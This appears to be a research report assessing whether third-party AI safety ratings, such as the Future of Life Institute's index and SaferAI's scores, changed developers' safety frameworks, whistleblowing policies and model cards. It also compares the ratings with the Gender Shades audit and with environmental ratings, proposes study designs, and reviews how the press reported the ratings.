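xAI published its draft safety framework in February 2025, four months after SaferAI had scored it at 0%. But the Seoul pledges came with a deadline: companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris that same month. A company that had done nothing until a rater embarrassed it might have published at any time, whereas the deadline explains both the month and why xAI issued something unfinished.

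On 17 July 2025, FLI advised xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice shortly before the EU's legal obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August. The final version of its framework is dated 20 August. Again, the law and the rater's advice called for the same thing within weeks of each other.

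The content of xAI's policy is slightly better evidence that the raters had influence. The policy sets numerical thresholds for the risks from chemical and biological weapons and from loss of control over AI. Raters had pressed for numbers, and the Future of Life Institute complains that companies still rarely use them. xAI also assigns "risk owners", who are responsible for particular risks, and clear risk ownership is one of SaferAI's criteria. But both ideas are common in risk management in other industries, so xAI didn't need a rater to suggest them. It probably wasn't copying California's SB 53 either. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while SB 53, which became law a month later, sets the number of deaths at 50.

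There is less evidence of a change in practice. xAI's framework doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model, and it allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks found in testing. One of FLI's experts called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". SaferAI's score of zero may have helped prompt xAI to write the framework, but its more detailed advice did not improve the revised framework, which SaferAI's researchers scored slightly lower than the previous version.

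Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in July 2025 and a much longer replacement in April 2026. The replacement adds loss of control as a risk category. It has a Chief AI Officer approve releases and a Director of Alignment and Risk carry out the assessments. Meta also promises a report on the risks of each major new model. SaferAI had already marked Meta down on many of these subjects, so the timing and some of the content are consistent with a response to its criticism. FLI's July 2025 recommendations to Meta didn't mention the framework.

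Meta's wording is closer to legal texts than to any rater's advice. Under the Code of Practice, companies should give the people who manage risks appropriate "human, financial and computational resources". Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk "human, financial, and computational resources". Meta had not signed the code, but it is still subject to the EU's AI Act, and its lawyers may have used the code as a guide to what regulators expect. Meta also says it will give authorities summaries of its assessments of risks from using models internally, which SB 53 requires of large developers.

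A change of management is another possible cause. FLI's experts noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a leadership reshuffle. New executives might have both rewritten the framework and decided to answer FLI's survey, in which case neither decision caused the other. The new framework was also not stronger in every respect, since it dropped Meta's only firm promise to stop developing a model that was too dangerous.

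### Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In mid-April, after critical press coverage, it published a safety report that several outside experts found thin. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledges. Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul pledges.

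The letter and FLI's July 2025 index came too late to have caused Google to publish in April. The press coverage came early enough, but Google had already said it would release a model card, so the coverage at most sped up the release. Criticism might still have affected how Google documented later models, though its survey answers about Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro show a mixed record.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a model card. Within days, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. A model card followed on 20 August.

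This time a rater's advice came before the change. On 17 July, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told xAI to do more risk assessment and publish the results in "upcoming model cards". But FLI had finished its scoring before Grok 4 came out, so it was not criticising Grok 4's missing model card. It also gave Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek the same advice, word for word. The researchers' criticism came earlier and was more specific.

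Another explanation for the card may be that xAI was preparing both it and its final safety framework to satisfy European regulators. The company published the two documents on the same day, less than three weeks after the EU's obligations took effect. In practice, xAI started to publish test results, but a year later one of FLI's experts still found "gaping holes" in them, including the lack of tests for whether its models could automate AI research.

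### Weakened promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause, the opposite of what raters wanted. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the companies' frameworks.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its precautions fall behind its models' abilities (2023) | Delay as needed, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
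| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk is "medium" or below after precautions | Halt development at the highest danger level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" (version 1) | A pause is something a response plan "may involve" (version 2), then no commitment (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
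| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level and do not release at the "high" level | Develop or release with safeguards (April 2026) |

Anthropic gave the fullest explanation, arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do. It said that taking strong precautions alone could be counterproductive, because if a careful company stops, less careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from Anthropic's own plans, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role.

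Some readers questioned how much Anthropic had originally promised. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that an early description of such policies was not explicit about a company pausing when others did not, but thought it would be strange to read it as allowing a company to continue whenever others did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" that could block a release.

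OpenAI also justifies its exception by pointing to competitors, but before relaxing its requirements, it must judge that doing so would not increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason to Anthropic's in its second version, saying that some precautions are much less useful unless other developers adopt them too, so its own adoption might depend on theirs. FLI's account of Meta's change does not include a reason from the company.

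FLI's experts objected that such exceptions encourage a race to the bottom, because every company can point to another that is less careful. FLI advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats. Most of this criticism came after the companies had changed their policies, so these cases don't show how companies respond to criticism beforehand. But the prospect of a worse grade was not enough to deter any of the four from retreating.

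The ratings may have done little to deter companies from weakening their commitments. OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI for outlining "a more robust risk management approach" in its framework. Anthropic's grade for its framework went up after it dropped its promise. A company could reasonably conclude from these results that it would gain more by adding detail than it would lose by withdrawing a commitment.

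Anthropic added some things that raters look for, including a commitment to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls this a positive change. The reviewers won't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe. Raters had long criticised the lack of independent audits, but legislators were interested in them too, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have one every year. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. FLI reviewed the second and still found no unconditional promise to pause.

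Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for slowing or pausing AI development if other leading companies in several countries do the same. This position is consistent with the reasons the companies gave for their retreats, but it does not commit any of them to slow down or pause first.

### How much of FLI's advice companies followed

Well-known cases alone could exaggerate or hide the influence of ratings, because people tend to remember striking examples. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report allows a more systematic check because it made 19 recommendations to individual companies. The table compares these recommendations with what the institute recorded a year later. The classification involves some judgement.

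| Company | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Companies clearly met only one recommendation, which was for Meta to assess risks more thoroughly and publish the results. In July 2026, FLI found that Meta had run more internal and external tests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish reports on new models, so the law could also explain the change.

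Anthropic has partly met the request for a whistleblowing policy. It has also partly met FLI's request for model cards that explain how each test relates to a particular risk. Anthropic now sets out its reasoning about specific threats in separate risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Google DeepMind disclosed more about its outside testers, and xAI published some test results.

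Three of FLI's four requests for a whistleblowing policy were not met. Zhipu had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and DeepSeek had none either. xAI finalised the draft framework that FLI had asked it to strengthen, but its grade for frameworks fell from D+ to D. FLI had also asked Google DeepMind to coordinate better with Google's policy team. A year later, FLI's experts still saw a gap between what DeepMind's chief executive says about safety and how Google behaves politically.

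Most of the unclear cases are recommendations too broad to check, such as the advice that OpenAI show "renewed commitment" to its original mission. FLI also told DeepSeek to fix its extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. FLI then dropped the two tests of resistance to attack from its index, so it can't easily tell whether DeepSeek fixed the problem.

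FLI also recommended that all seven companies publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the superhuman AI they hope to build. In July 2026, it found no explicit strategy at any of them. Meta's reply to the 2026 survey, covered earlier, met one of FLI's December 2025 recommendations. FLI's other recommendations from December 2025 overlapped with those from July 2026, which repeat old complaints about vague danger thresholds.

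Compliance with FLI's advice was poor, given that the advice was meant to be easy. FLI may still have had some influence, since a company may have adopted part of a recommendation earlier than it otherwise would have. But companies that received identical advice responded very differently. Of the four that FLI told to do more risk assessment, one did, one made some progress and two did not. Differences between the companies, such as their management and the laws that apply to them, therefore mattered more than the advice they shared.

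### What raters and company staff say

Raters have made few specific claims about policies they changed. SaferAI had its clearest influence on G42's framework, by helping to write it. Stein-Perlman had doubted that AI Lab Watch would attract much attention, and he did not claim that companies would change because of it. FLI lists his site's last update as September 2025. Tegmark did not name a policy in his remark to Axios about internal discussions (covered earlier).

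Company statements about why policies changed are even scarcer, and most of them give reasons other than outside criticism. OpenAI said it was already revising its whistleblowing policy, which is evidence against AIWI's influence. The company had a reason to present the revision as its own idea, but it made the statement directly to a group that could have asked for proof.

In its own review of the RSP, which Mowshowitz summarises, Anthropic credited the policy rather than ratings with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks, and reported that California and New York had then written the idea into law. Anthropic has an interest in this account too, but the order of events supports it, since Anthropic published its framework in 2023, before any of the four main raters had assessed one. If Anthropic is right, the raters were measuring a practice that competitors and legislators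 were already spreading. The Information likewise suggested that OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy could pressure other AI companies to follow.

Nobody inside a rated company has publicly credited a rating with any of the changes described here. This is only weak evidence that the ratings had no influence, because internal disputes rarely become public and confidentiality agreements may keep employees quiet. Still, a claim that the ratings influenced these changes needs some support, and public statements from staff do not provide it.

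In the table below, "strong" would mean that a change followed a rater's criticism, matched it closely and had no equally good alternative explanation, or that someone at the company confirmed the connection. "Weak" means the timing and at least some of the content fit, but other causes explain the change just as well. "None" means the timing or direction is wrong.

| Change | After a rater's criticism? | Matches the request? | Main rival causes | Evidence of influence |
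|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy, October 2024 | No | Not applicable | Scandal over non-disparagement agreements | None |
| Anthropic publishes part of its whistleblowing policy, December 2025 | Yes | Partly | EU code, SB 53 | Weak |
| OpenAI expands its whistleblowing policy, January 2026 | Yes, but OpenAI says it had already begun | Largely | Earlier revision, SB 53 | Weak, and for AIWI only |
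| xAI publishes a draft and then a final framework, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Seoul deadline, EU AI Act | Weak |
| Meta rewrites its framework, April 2026 | Yes | Partly | SB 53, EU AI Act, new leadership | Weak |
| Google publishes a late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | No | Not applicable | Google's own plans, press criticism | None |
| xAI publishes a late model card for Grok 4, August 2025 | Yes, but the advice was general | Partly | Criticism from rivals' researchers, EU AI Act | Weak |
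| Four companies weaken promises to pause, 2025–2026 | Mostly no | No, the opposite | Competition | None |

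## Studies that compare rated and unrated companies

Most of the policy changes above have a rival explanation, often a new law, that fits about as well as the rating does. If similar companies faced the same law but nobody rated them, a researcher could measure how much they changed and subtract it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among rated companies − change among unrated companies

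Suppose a researcher checks companies for 20 safety policies before a new rating and again a year later. The rated companies go from an average of 10 policies to 14, and the unrated companies go from 6 to 9. The rated companies gained four policies and the unrated companies gained three, so the estimated effect of the rating is one policy. Looking only at the rated companies would give an estimate of four. Comparing the groups only at the end would give an estimate of five, but the rated companies were already four policies ahead before the rating existed.

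The two groups can start at different levels, as they do here, but the method assumes that both would have gained the same number of policies without the rating. Nobody can check this directly, although it is more believable if the groups gained policies at a similar rate in earlier years. The method also assumes that the rating has no effect on the unrated companies. If they adopted one of their three new policies because they had read the rating, its true effect on the rated companies was two policies, twice the estimate.

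### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known AI study that makes this comparison covers facial analysis products from 2017 and 2018. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii identified people as male or female. Their study, Gender Shades, used photographs of parliamentarians, fairly evenly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent each company the paper on 19 December 2017 without revealing which others they had tested, and named all three publicly in February 2018.

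Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the small facial recognition firm Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
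|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, for whom the rates were already near zero. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

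The main weakness of the comparison is the empty cells in the table. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in May 2017, so we can't calculate how much their gaps changed. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points then, it would have narrowed by more than IBM's did, even though no audit had named Amazon. If it had been 31 points all along, the comparison would strongly suggest that the audit had an effect. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot tell how fast the unnamed companies had improved.

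The researchers chose Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos had therefore read the audit and taken an interest in it, which makes it a poor stand-in for a company that the audit never reached. The comparison also covers only five companies. The three named companies had the three lowest error rates in August 2018, but there are only ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so a random draw would produce the same result one time in ten.

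*The Impact of Auditing for Algorithmic Bias*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, therefore warns that the study "does not prove" that the audit caused the companies' response. There is better evidence in the announcements of the new versions, where IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades. Together with the timing, these references make it likely that the audit at least hastened the companies' improvements. No AI developer has referred to a safety rating in this way in any of the cases described earlier.

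The audit also targeted a problem that was unusually easy to measure and fix. Any customer could measure the error rate, and the companies seem to have reduced it largely by collecting more varied training data. A developer can't fix its whistleblowing arrangements or its plan for controlling advanced AI by collecting more data. Even so, the measured error rate depended on who tested the software. IBM, which counted only the answers about which its software was more than 99% confident, reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%.

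In a later, expanded version of the paper, Raji and Buolamwini still concluded that the audit had motivated the companies, but they were more guarded about what the companies had achieved. They cited a US government study of 189 facial recognition algorithms, which tested the separate task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Companies that had fixed their gender classifiers had not necessarily fixed their other facial recognition systems. Raji and Buolamwini warned that a narrow audit can lead companies to improve only on the groups and tasks it covers. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to improve its data by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this use.

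The comparison may miss some of the audit's effect, because Gender Shades may also have influenced Amazon, which it didn't name. Shareholders cited the audit in a letter urging Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police. In June 2020, after large protests over racial equality, Amazon paused those sales, Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law, and IBM left the market altogether. If Gender Shades contributed to these decisions, subtracting Amazon's change from the others' would remove part of its effect.

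### How polluters responded to ratings

Researchers outside AI have had better data. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms, some of which KLD Research & Analytics had rated on their environmental record. KLD rated companies for investors who wanted socially responsible ones. In the early 2000s it began covering far more American firms, which it chose because they belonged to stock market indexes based on company size. Since the firms had not volunteered and KLD had not picked them for their pollution, Chatterji and Toffel could treat the expansion as an outside event.

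The outcome was also measured independently of the rater. American law requires factories in certain industries to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not anyone rates the firm, and the agency can fine those that don't. According to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015), Chatterji and Toffel found that firms with poor ratings tended to cut emissions more than firms with better ratings or none.

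Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, examined the same expansion using data on 252 firms between 2000 and 2004. They too found that poorly rated firms cut emissions more than unrated ones. But in their basic comparison, so did firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings, whose estimated cuts were if anything larger than those of poorly rated firms. Embarrassment over a bad rating may therefore not be the main reason firms respond.

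The study mainly examined whether ratings affect firms that the rater leaves out. On average, unrated firms did not cut their emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors, but those in heavily regulated industries, such as mining, chemicals and utilities, did. They may have copied their rated competitors or expected to be rated next. In those industries, a plain difference-in-differences estimate of the ratings' effect would be too low, because the unrated firms used for comparison also cut their emissions. Leading AI developers face a growing number of safety laws, so the same problem could arise in studies of them.

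Ratings by KLD did not always improve behaviour. Two professors at Brigham Young University studied 379 firms from the 1990s and found that firms cut charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD gave them high marks for philanthropy (BYU Marriott, 2022). *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes this as contrary to expectations. The professors suggest that firms may not welcome praise for something their audience dislikes, and corporate philanthropy was more controversial in the 1990s. An AI developer whose investors want faster releases might similarly cut back on safety after a good grade, so a study of AI ratings should be able to detect harm as well as benefit.

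The emissions results don't transfer easily to AI. Many factories could cut pollution cheaply and quickly. Sharkey and Bromley mention an electrical equipment firm that wasted less copper by cutting its wire more precisely, and a chemicals firm that had supervisors check for leaks every four hours. An AI developer can publish a policy just as cheaply, but delaying a profitable model would be expensive. KLD's ratings also went to investors who were already using them to choose shares, while it is unclear who makes decisions based on an AI safety grade. Nobody collects a yearly measure of AI safety comparable to pounds of toxic chemicals emitted.

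### The missing comparison group

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared rated AI developers with unrated ones in this way. The closest comparisons are in the 2025 FMTI, but the index had rated every company in them. For example, Wan and colleagues found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. They infer that large companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. That is plausible, and it would mean that the index puts some pressure on companies. But the five companies are also similar in size and legal exposure, and might have disclosed similar amounts without being scored.

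The companies that would make the best comparison group already have ratings. FLI does not grade Amazon or Microsoft, but the FMTI scores Amazon, and AI Lab Watch has scored Microsoft. Unrated developers are mostly smaller or build on other companies' models, so there is little reason to expect their safety policies to have developed at the same pace as those of rated companies.

Subtracting the change among unrated companies from the change among rated ones removes the effect of a law or scandal only if both groups are affected about equally. SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, which are mostly the ones that raters choose. If the law led each rated company to publish three new policies and the small unrated companies to publish none, the subtraction would make all three look like effects of the rating.

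SaferAI's criteria and FLI's recommendations are public, so a safety manager at an unrated company could also use them as a checklist. This would bias the estimate in the opposite direction from SB 53, and there is no way to know whether the two biases would cancel out.

Finally, the raters produce most of the available measurements themselves, so few comparable measurements exist for unrated companies, and publishing a score for an unrated company would make it a rated one. The raters' methods also change between editions, and several indicators depend on what companies tell them. A company new to FLI's index could gain points simply because FLI had started surveying it and it answered.

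### Too few companies

Even with a perfect comparison group, the small number of companies would be a problem. Suppose a researcher follows nine similar companies, one of which receives its first rating, and calculates how much more that company improved than the average of the other eight. To see whether chance could explain the difference, she repeats the calculation for each of the other companies as if it were the newly rated one. The p-value of this permutation test is the share of the nine results that are at least as large as the real one.

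The real result is always one of the nine, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/9, or about 0.11, even if the newly rated company transforms its safety practices and the other eight do nothing. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 would take at least 20 companies if only one of them were newly rated. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 FMTI but scored only 13 of them.

In general, the minimum is:

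lowest possible p-value = 1 ÷ (number of ways to choose the newly rated companies)

With two newly rated companies out of nine, there are 36 possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value drops to 1/36, or about 0.03. The next smallest is 2/36, or about 0.06, so the result falls below 0.05 only if the two newly rated companies improved more than all the others. A delay at one of them, such as a slow legal review, could prevent that. The test also assumes that each of the nine companies was equally likely to be chosen, but raters usually add a company because it has become prominent.

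Nine companies scored on FLI's 37 indicators give 333 observations, but these carry much less information than 333 independent ones would, because one new executive can change a company's score on a dozen indicators at once. Sharkey and Bromley, who had 252 firms, allowed for this kind of dependence by grouping each firm's results over the years.

### Studies that raters could run

A rater creates a small natural experiment whenever it adds a company. FLI added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. A researcher could score each company's archived documents from before and after it was added, and compare the change with that at companies FLI had not yet added. The estimate would be hard to interpret because another index has often rated the company already. Mistral had been in the FMTI for two years before FLI graded it, and DeepSeek was in FLI's index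 before it was in the FMTI.

Raters would learn more about the effect of their ratings if they chose at random which companies to rate first. For example, a rater could take twelve smaller developers that nobody has yet assessed, randomly pick six to grade this year, and grade the other six next year. The rater then couldn't favour companies that were about to improve anyway. There are 924 ways to pick the six, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. The six waiting companies might prepare early, which would make the effect look too small. The rater could reduce this problem by not announcing which companies come next.

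It is too late to use that design with the largest developers, but a rater could still randomise which suggestions it promotes. SaferAI could randomly pick about half of its suggestions for each company (390 of the 780 in total), promote those in its press releases and meetings, and leave the rest only in the full results. Suppose that a year later the companies had adopted 30% of the promoted suggestions and 20% of the others. If the suggestions were independent of one another, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, so this ten-point difference would be good evidence that promotion works. With only the 19 company recommendations that FLI made in July 2025, chance could produce a difference of almost 40 points.

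This design deals well with the other possible causes that weaken the case studies, because a new law or a new chief executive at Meta would, on average, affect Meta's promoted and unpromoted suggestions equally. The suggestions are not fully independent, since a company that rewrites its framework may adopt twenty of them at once, so the true margin of error would be wider than six points. The experiment would also measure only the effect of publicizing particular suggestions, and would miss other ways a company might respond to its overall grade. Some people would object to giving half of the safety measures less publicity for the sake of an experiment, but SaferAI could promote those measures a year later.

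Each of these studies should choose the outcomes it will measure before the ratings appear, and someone other than the rater should score those outcomes. The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues is a partial model. They took their 30 indicators word for word from the commitments, ignored anything published after 31 December 2024, and used the same search query in an AI search engine for every company and indicator. But they refined their scoring criteria while scoring, which would let knowledge of the results influence the criteria. In a study of whether ratings influence companies, researchers should refine the criteria beforehand on companies outside the sample. The scorers should also not know which companies were newly rated or which suggestions the rater had promoted.

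Researchers who score companies from their documents would mostly be measuring disclosure. To study what the companies do in practice, they could test the products, as Gender Shades did. Anyone with access to a model can check how often it helps with dangerous requests, whether or not its developer has a rating. Researchers would have to test the models of every company in the study before the rating came out, and again afterward.

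## How the press and governments have used the ratings

A developer that ignores its rating may still have to answer journalists' questions about it or obey a law based on it. News stories about FLI's index have mostly reported a verdict on the whole industry, with little about what any one company should change. The FMTI team says that its first edition shaped the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, but the wording of the US bill suggests that it drew on other sources.

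### What nine news stories carried

The sample is nine stories from six large outlets about FLI's July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions. It is not a full count of the coverage, and five of the stories are about the December edition.

In July 2025, the Fortune story *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) gave the index one paragraph. Semafor ran a story mainly about SaferAI and, five days later, a short item on both raters, *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Reuters, the Independent and Axios covered the December edition, Axios in *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). Euronews covered it in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies), and Fortune republished *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) from the newsletter Tech Brew. Axios published the ninth story in July 2026.

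The table covers the information about FLI's rating in each story's text, but not in its pictures. "Partly" means that the text included some of the information, such as the top three places.

| Story | FLI edition | Overall grades | Ranking | How FLI grades | Company's reply | FLI's campaigning | Advice to named companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan (Fortune) | July 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
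| Semafor, 18 July | July 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Semafor, 23 July | July 2025 | Anthropic's only | First place only | No | No | No | No |
| Kachwala (Reuters) | December 2025 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Axios | December 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Davies (Euronews) | December 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kulp (Fortune) | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
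| The Independent | December 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Axios | July 2026 | Six of nine | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only three of the nine stories give any company's overall grade, and only Kulp's gives the full ranking. In six of the headlines, the companies as a group "flunk", are "unprepared" or "fail to meet global standards". This counts against the theory that ratings make companies compete, because an executive who reads that all eight developers have failed has little reason to fear that customers will leave for a better one.

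FLI had tried to draw attention to the competition. It titled its press release for the July 2025 edition *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), but none of the three stories from that month mentions that Google DeepMind had fallen behind. Semafor did report that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, but it was referring to SaferAI's rating.

Rankings were more prominent in press coverage in July 2026. Axios and the news agency AFP both reported Meta's rise to fourth place and xAI's fall to seventh, which FLI had listed among its key findings. The South African broadcaster eNCA published the AFP story as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. But Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, so the rise that the press reported was weak evidence that Meta had improved.

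Some stories overstated what the ratings measure. The Independent promised in its headline to reveal the "most harmful" AI, although FLI grades companies' precautions and disclosures, not the harm their products cause. The same story said Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. That was true of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but Z.ai had finished ahead of Meta.

SaferAI scored what companies promised in their frameworks, not what they did, but Semafor told readers that a score of 100% meant a company had carried out safety measures in an exemplary way. Semafor also described the October 2024 round as the same analysis, so readers would have taken Meta's rise as a change at Meta, although SaferAI's method had also changed.

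### Whether readers learned who was grading

Four of the nine stories made clear that FLI campaigns on the subject it grades. The caveat in Axios's July 2026 story, covered earlier, was the most direct. Axios also named three of the graders who share FLI's concerns, and noted that one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had given dire warnings about AI at a UN conference that week. In December 2025, Axios had mentioned FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had signed the letter.

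Reuters handled the same background less clearly. Kachwala wrote that Musk had supported FLI in its early years, but not that he owned one of the eight companies it was grading. The story then reported that a group including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had called in October for a ban on developing superintelligence. Davies told Euronews's readers that FLI had organised that appeal, but Kachwala did not mention it. Someone who read only the Reuters story could have mistaken the appeal for independent support for FLI's ratings.

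Davies and the Independent both quoted Russell's demand that companies show they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. Both introduced him as a Berkeley professor without saying that he was on the grading panel. Davies also attributed one of the index's main findings to "independent analysts who studied the report". These were presumably the graders themselves, so the story made it sound as if outsiders had confirmed the finding.

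The public radio programme Here & Now described the 2026 edition as a "third-party review" in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). FLI is independent of the companies, but it is not neutral about what they should do, and it gives them credit for endorsing the October statement.

A story about a failing grade puts more pressure on a developer if readers think the grade came from a neutral inspector rather than a campaign group. A developer can also dismiss a critical story more easily when the reporter has left out something relevant about the critic. FLI's findings can still be correct, and readers can check many of them, such as whether a company has published a safety framework.

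### Advice that a company could act on

Of the nine stories, only the Euronews story reported recommendations to particular companies. According to Davies, FLI advised Z.ai to publish a full safety framework that explains how it makes decisions, Meta to clarify its methods and share stronger evaluations, and Alibaba Cloud to do better on benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Davies also reported specific complaints about the leading companies, such as that Anthropic had discontinued human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

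Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute repeated its advice to Z.ai. It credited Meta with a more detailed framework and Alibaba Cloud with better benchmark results than its experts had expected. But Meta had legal and managerial reasons to rewrite its framework, and every developer wants good benchmark results. The companies could also read the advice in FLI's report, so the Euronews story could have added pressure but no new information.

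The other stories concentrated on existential safety, the domain in which every company did badly. Kulp and the Independent both opened with it. FLI asks more survey questions about whistleblowing than about anything else, but Kulp's story mentioned it only once, as an example of progress at Google. Scripps News mentioned in *AI safety report warns industry is structurally unprepared for rising risks* that some companies lacked policies to protect employees who raise concerns. Semafor named two of SaferAI's 65 criteria, on outside testing and how often companies evaluate their models, but none of its 780 suggestions.

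One practical reason is that a reporter with 500 words can explain that nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence, whereas "assign a risk owner" needs a paragraph of background and interests few readers. But a company could appoint a risk owner next month, so coverage puts the least pressure on companies to make the changes that are easiest for them.

Nolan's Fortune story about xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report used FLI's index as background. It appeared on 17 July 2025, the day FLI published the summer edition. After describing the missing report and Musk's own warnings about AI, Nolan cited the index as evidence that no major company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI. The story didn't mention that FLI had just given xAI a D, or that FLI had advised xAI that day to publish test results in its model cards, which was almost exactly the subject of the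 story.

The index gave Fortune's story some context, but the news was that xAI had released the model and that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, had called the lack of reporting "reckless". Fortune would almost certainly have run much the same story without FLI.

### The transparency index and two American bills

Officials can mention a rating, cite a score as evidence, turn an indicator into a legal requirement, or change the text of a law because of the rating. Mentions and citations are easy to prove because they name the rating. It is harder to show that a legal requirement was based on an indicator, and harder still to show that a law would have been different without the rating.

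Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 FMTI "was incorporated into major AI policy efforts", and name the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and the Foundation Model Transparency Act in the US Congress. They don't quote either text or cite a legislator.

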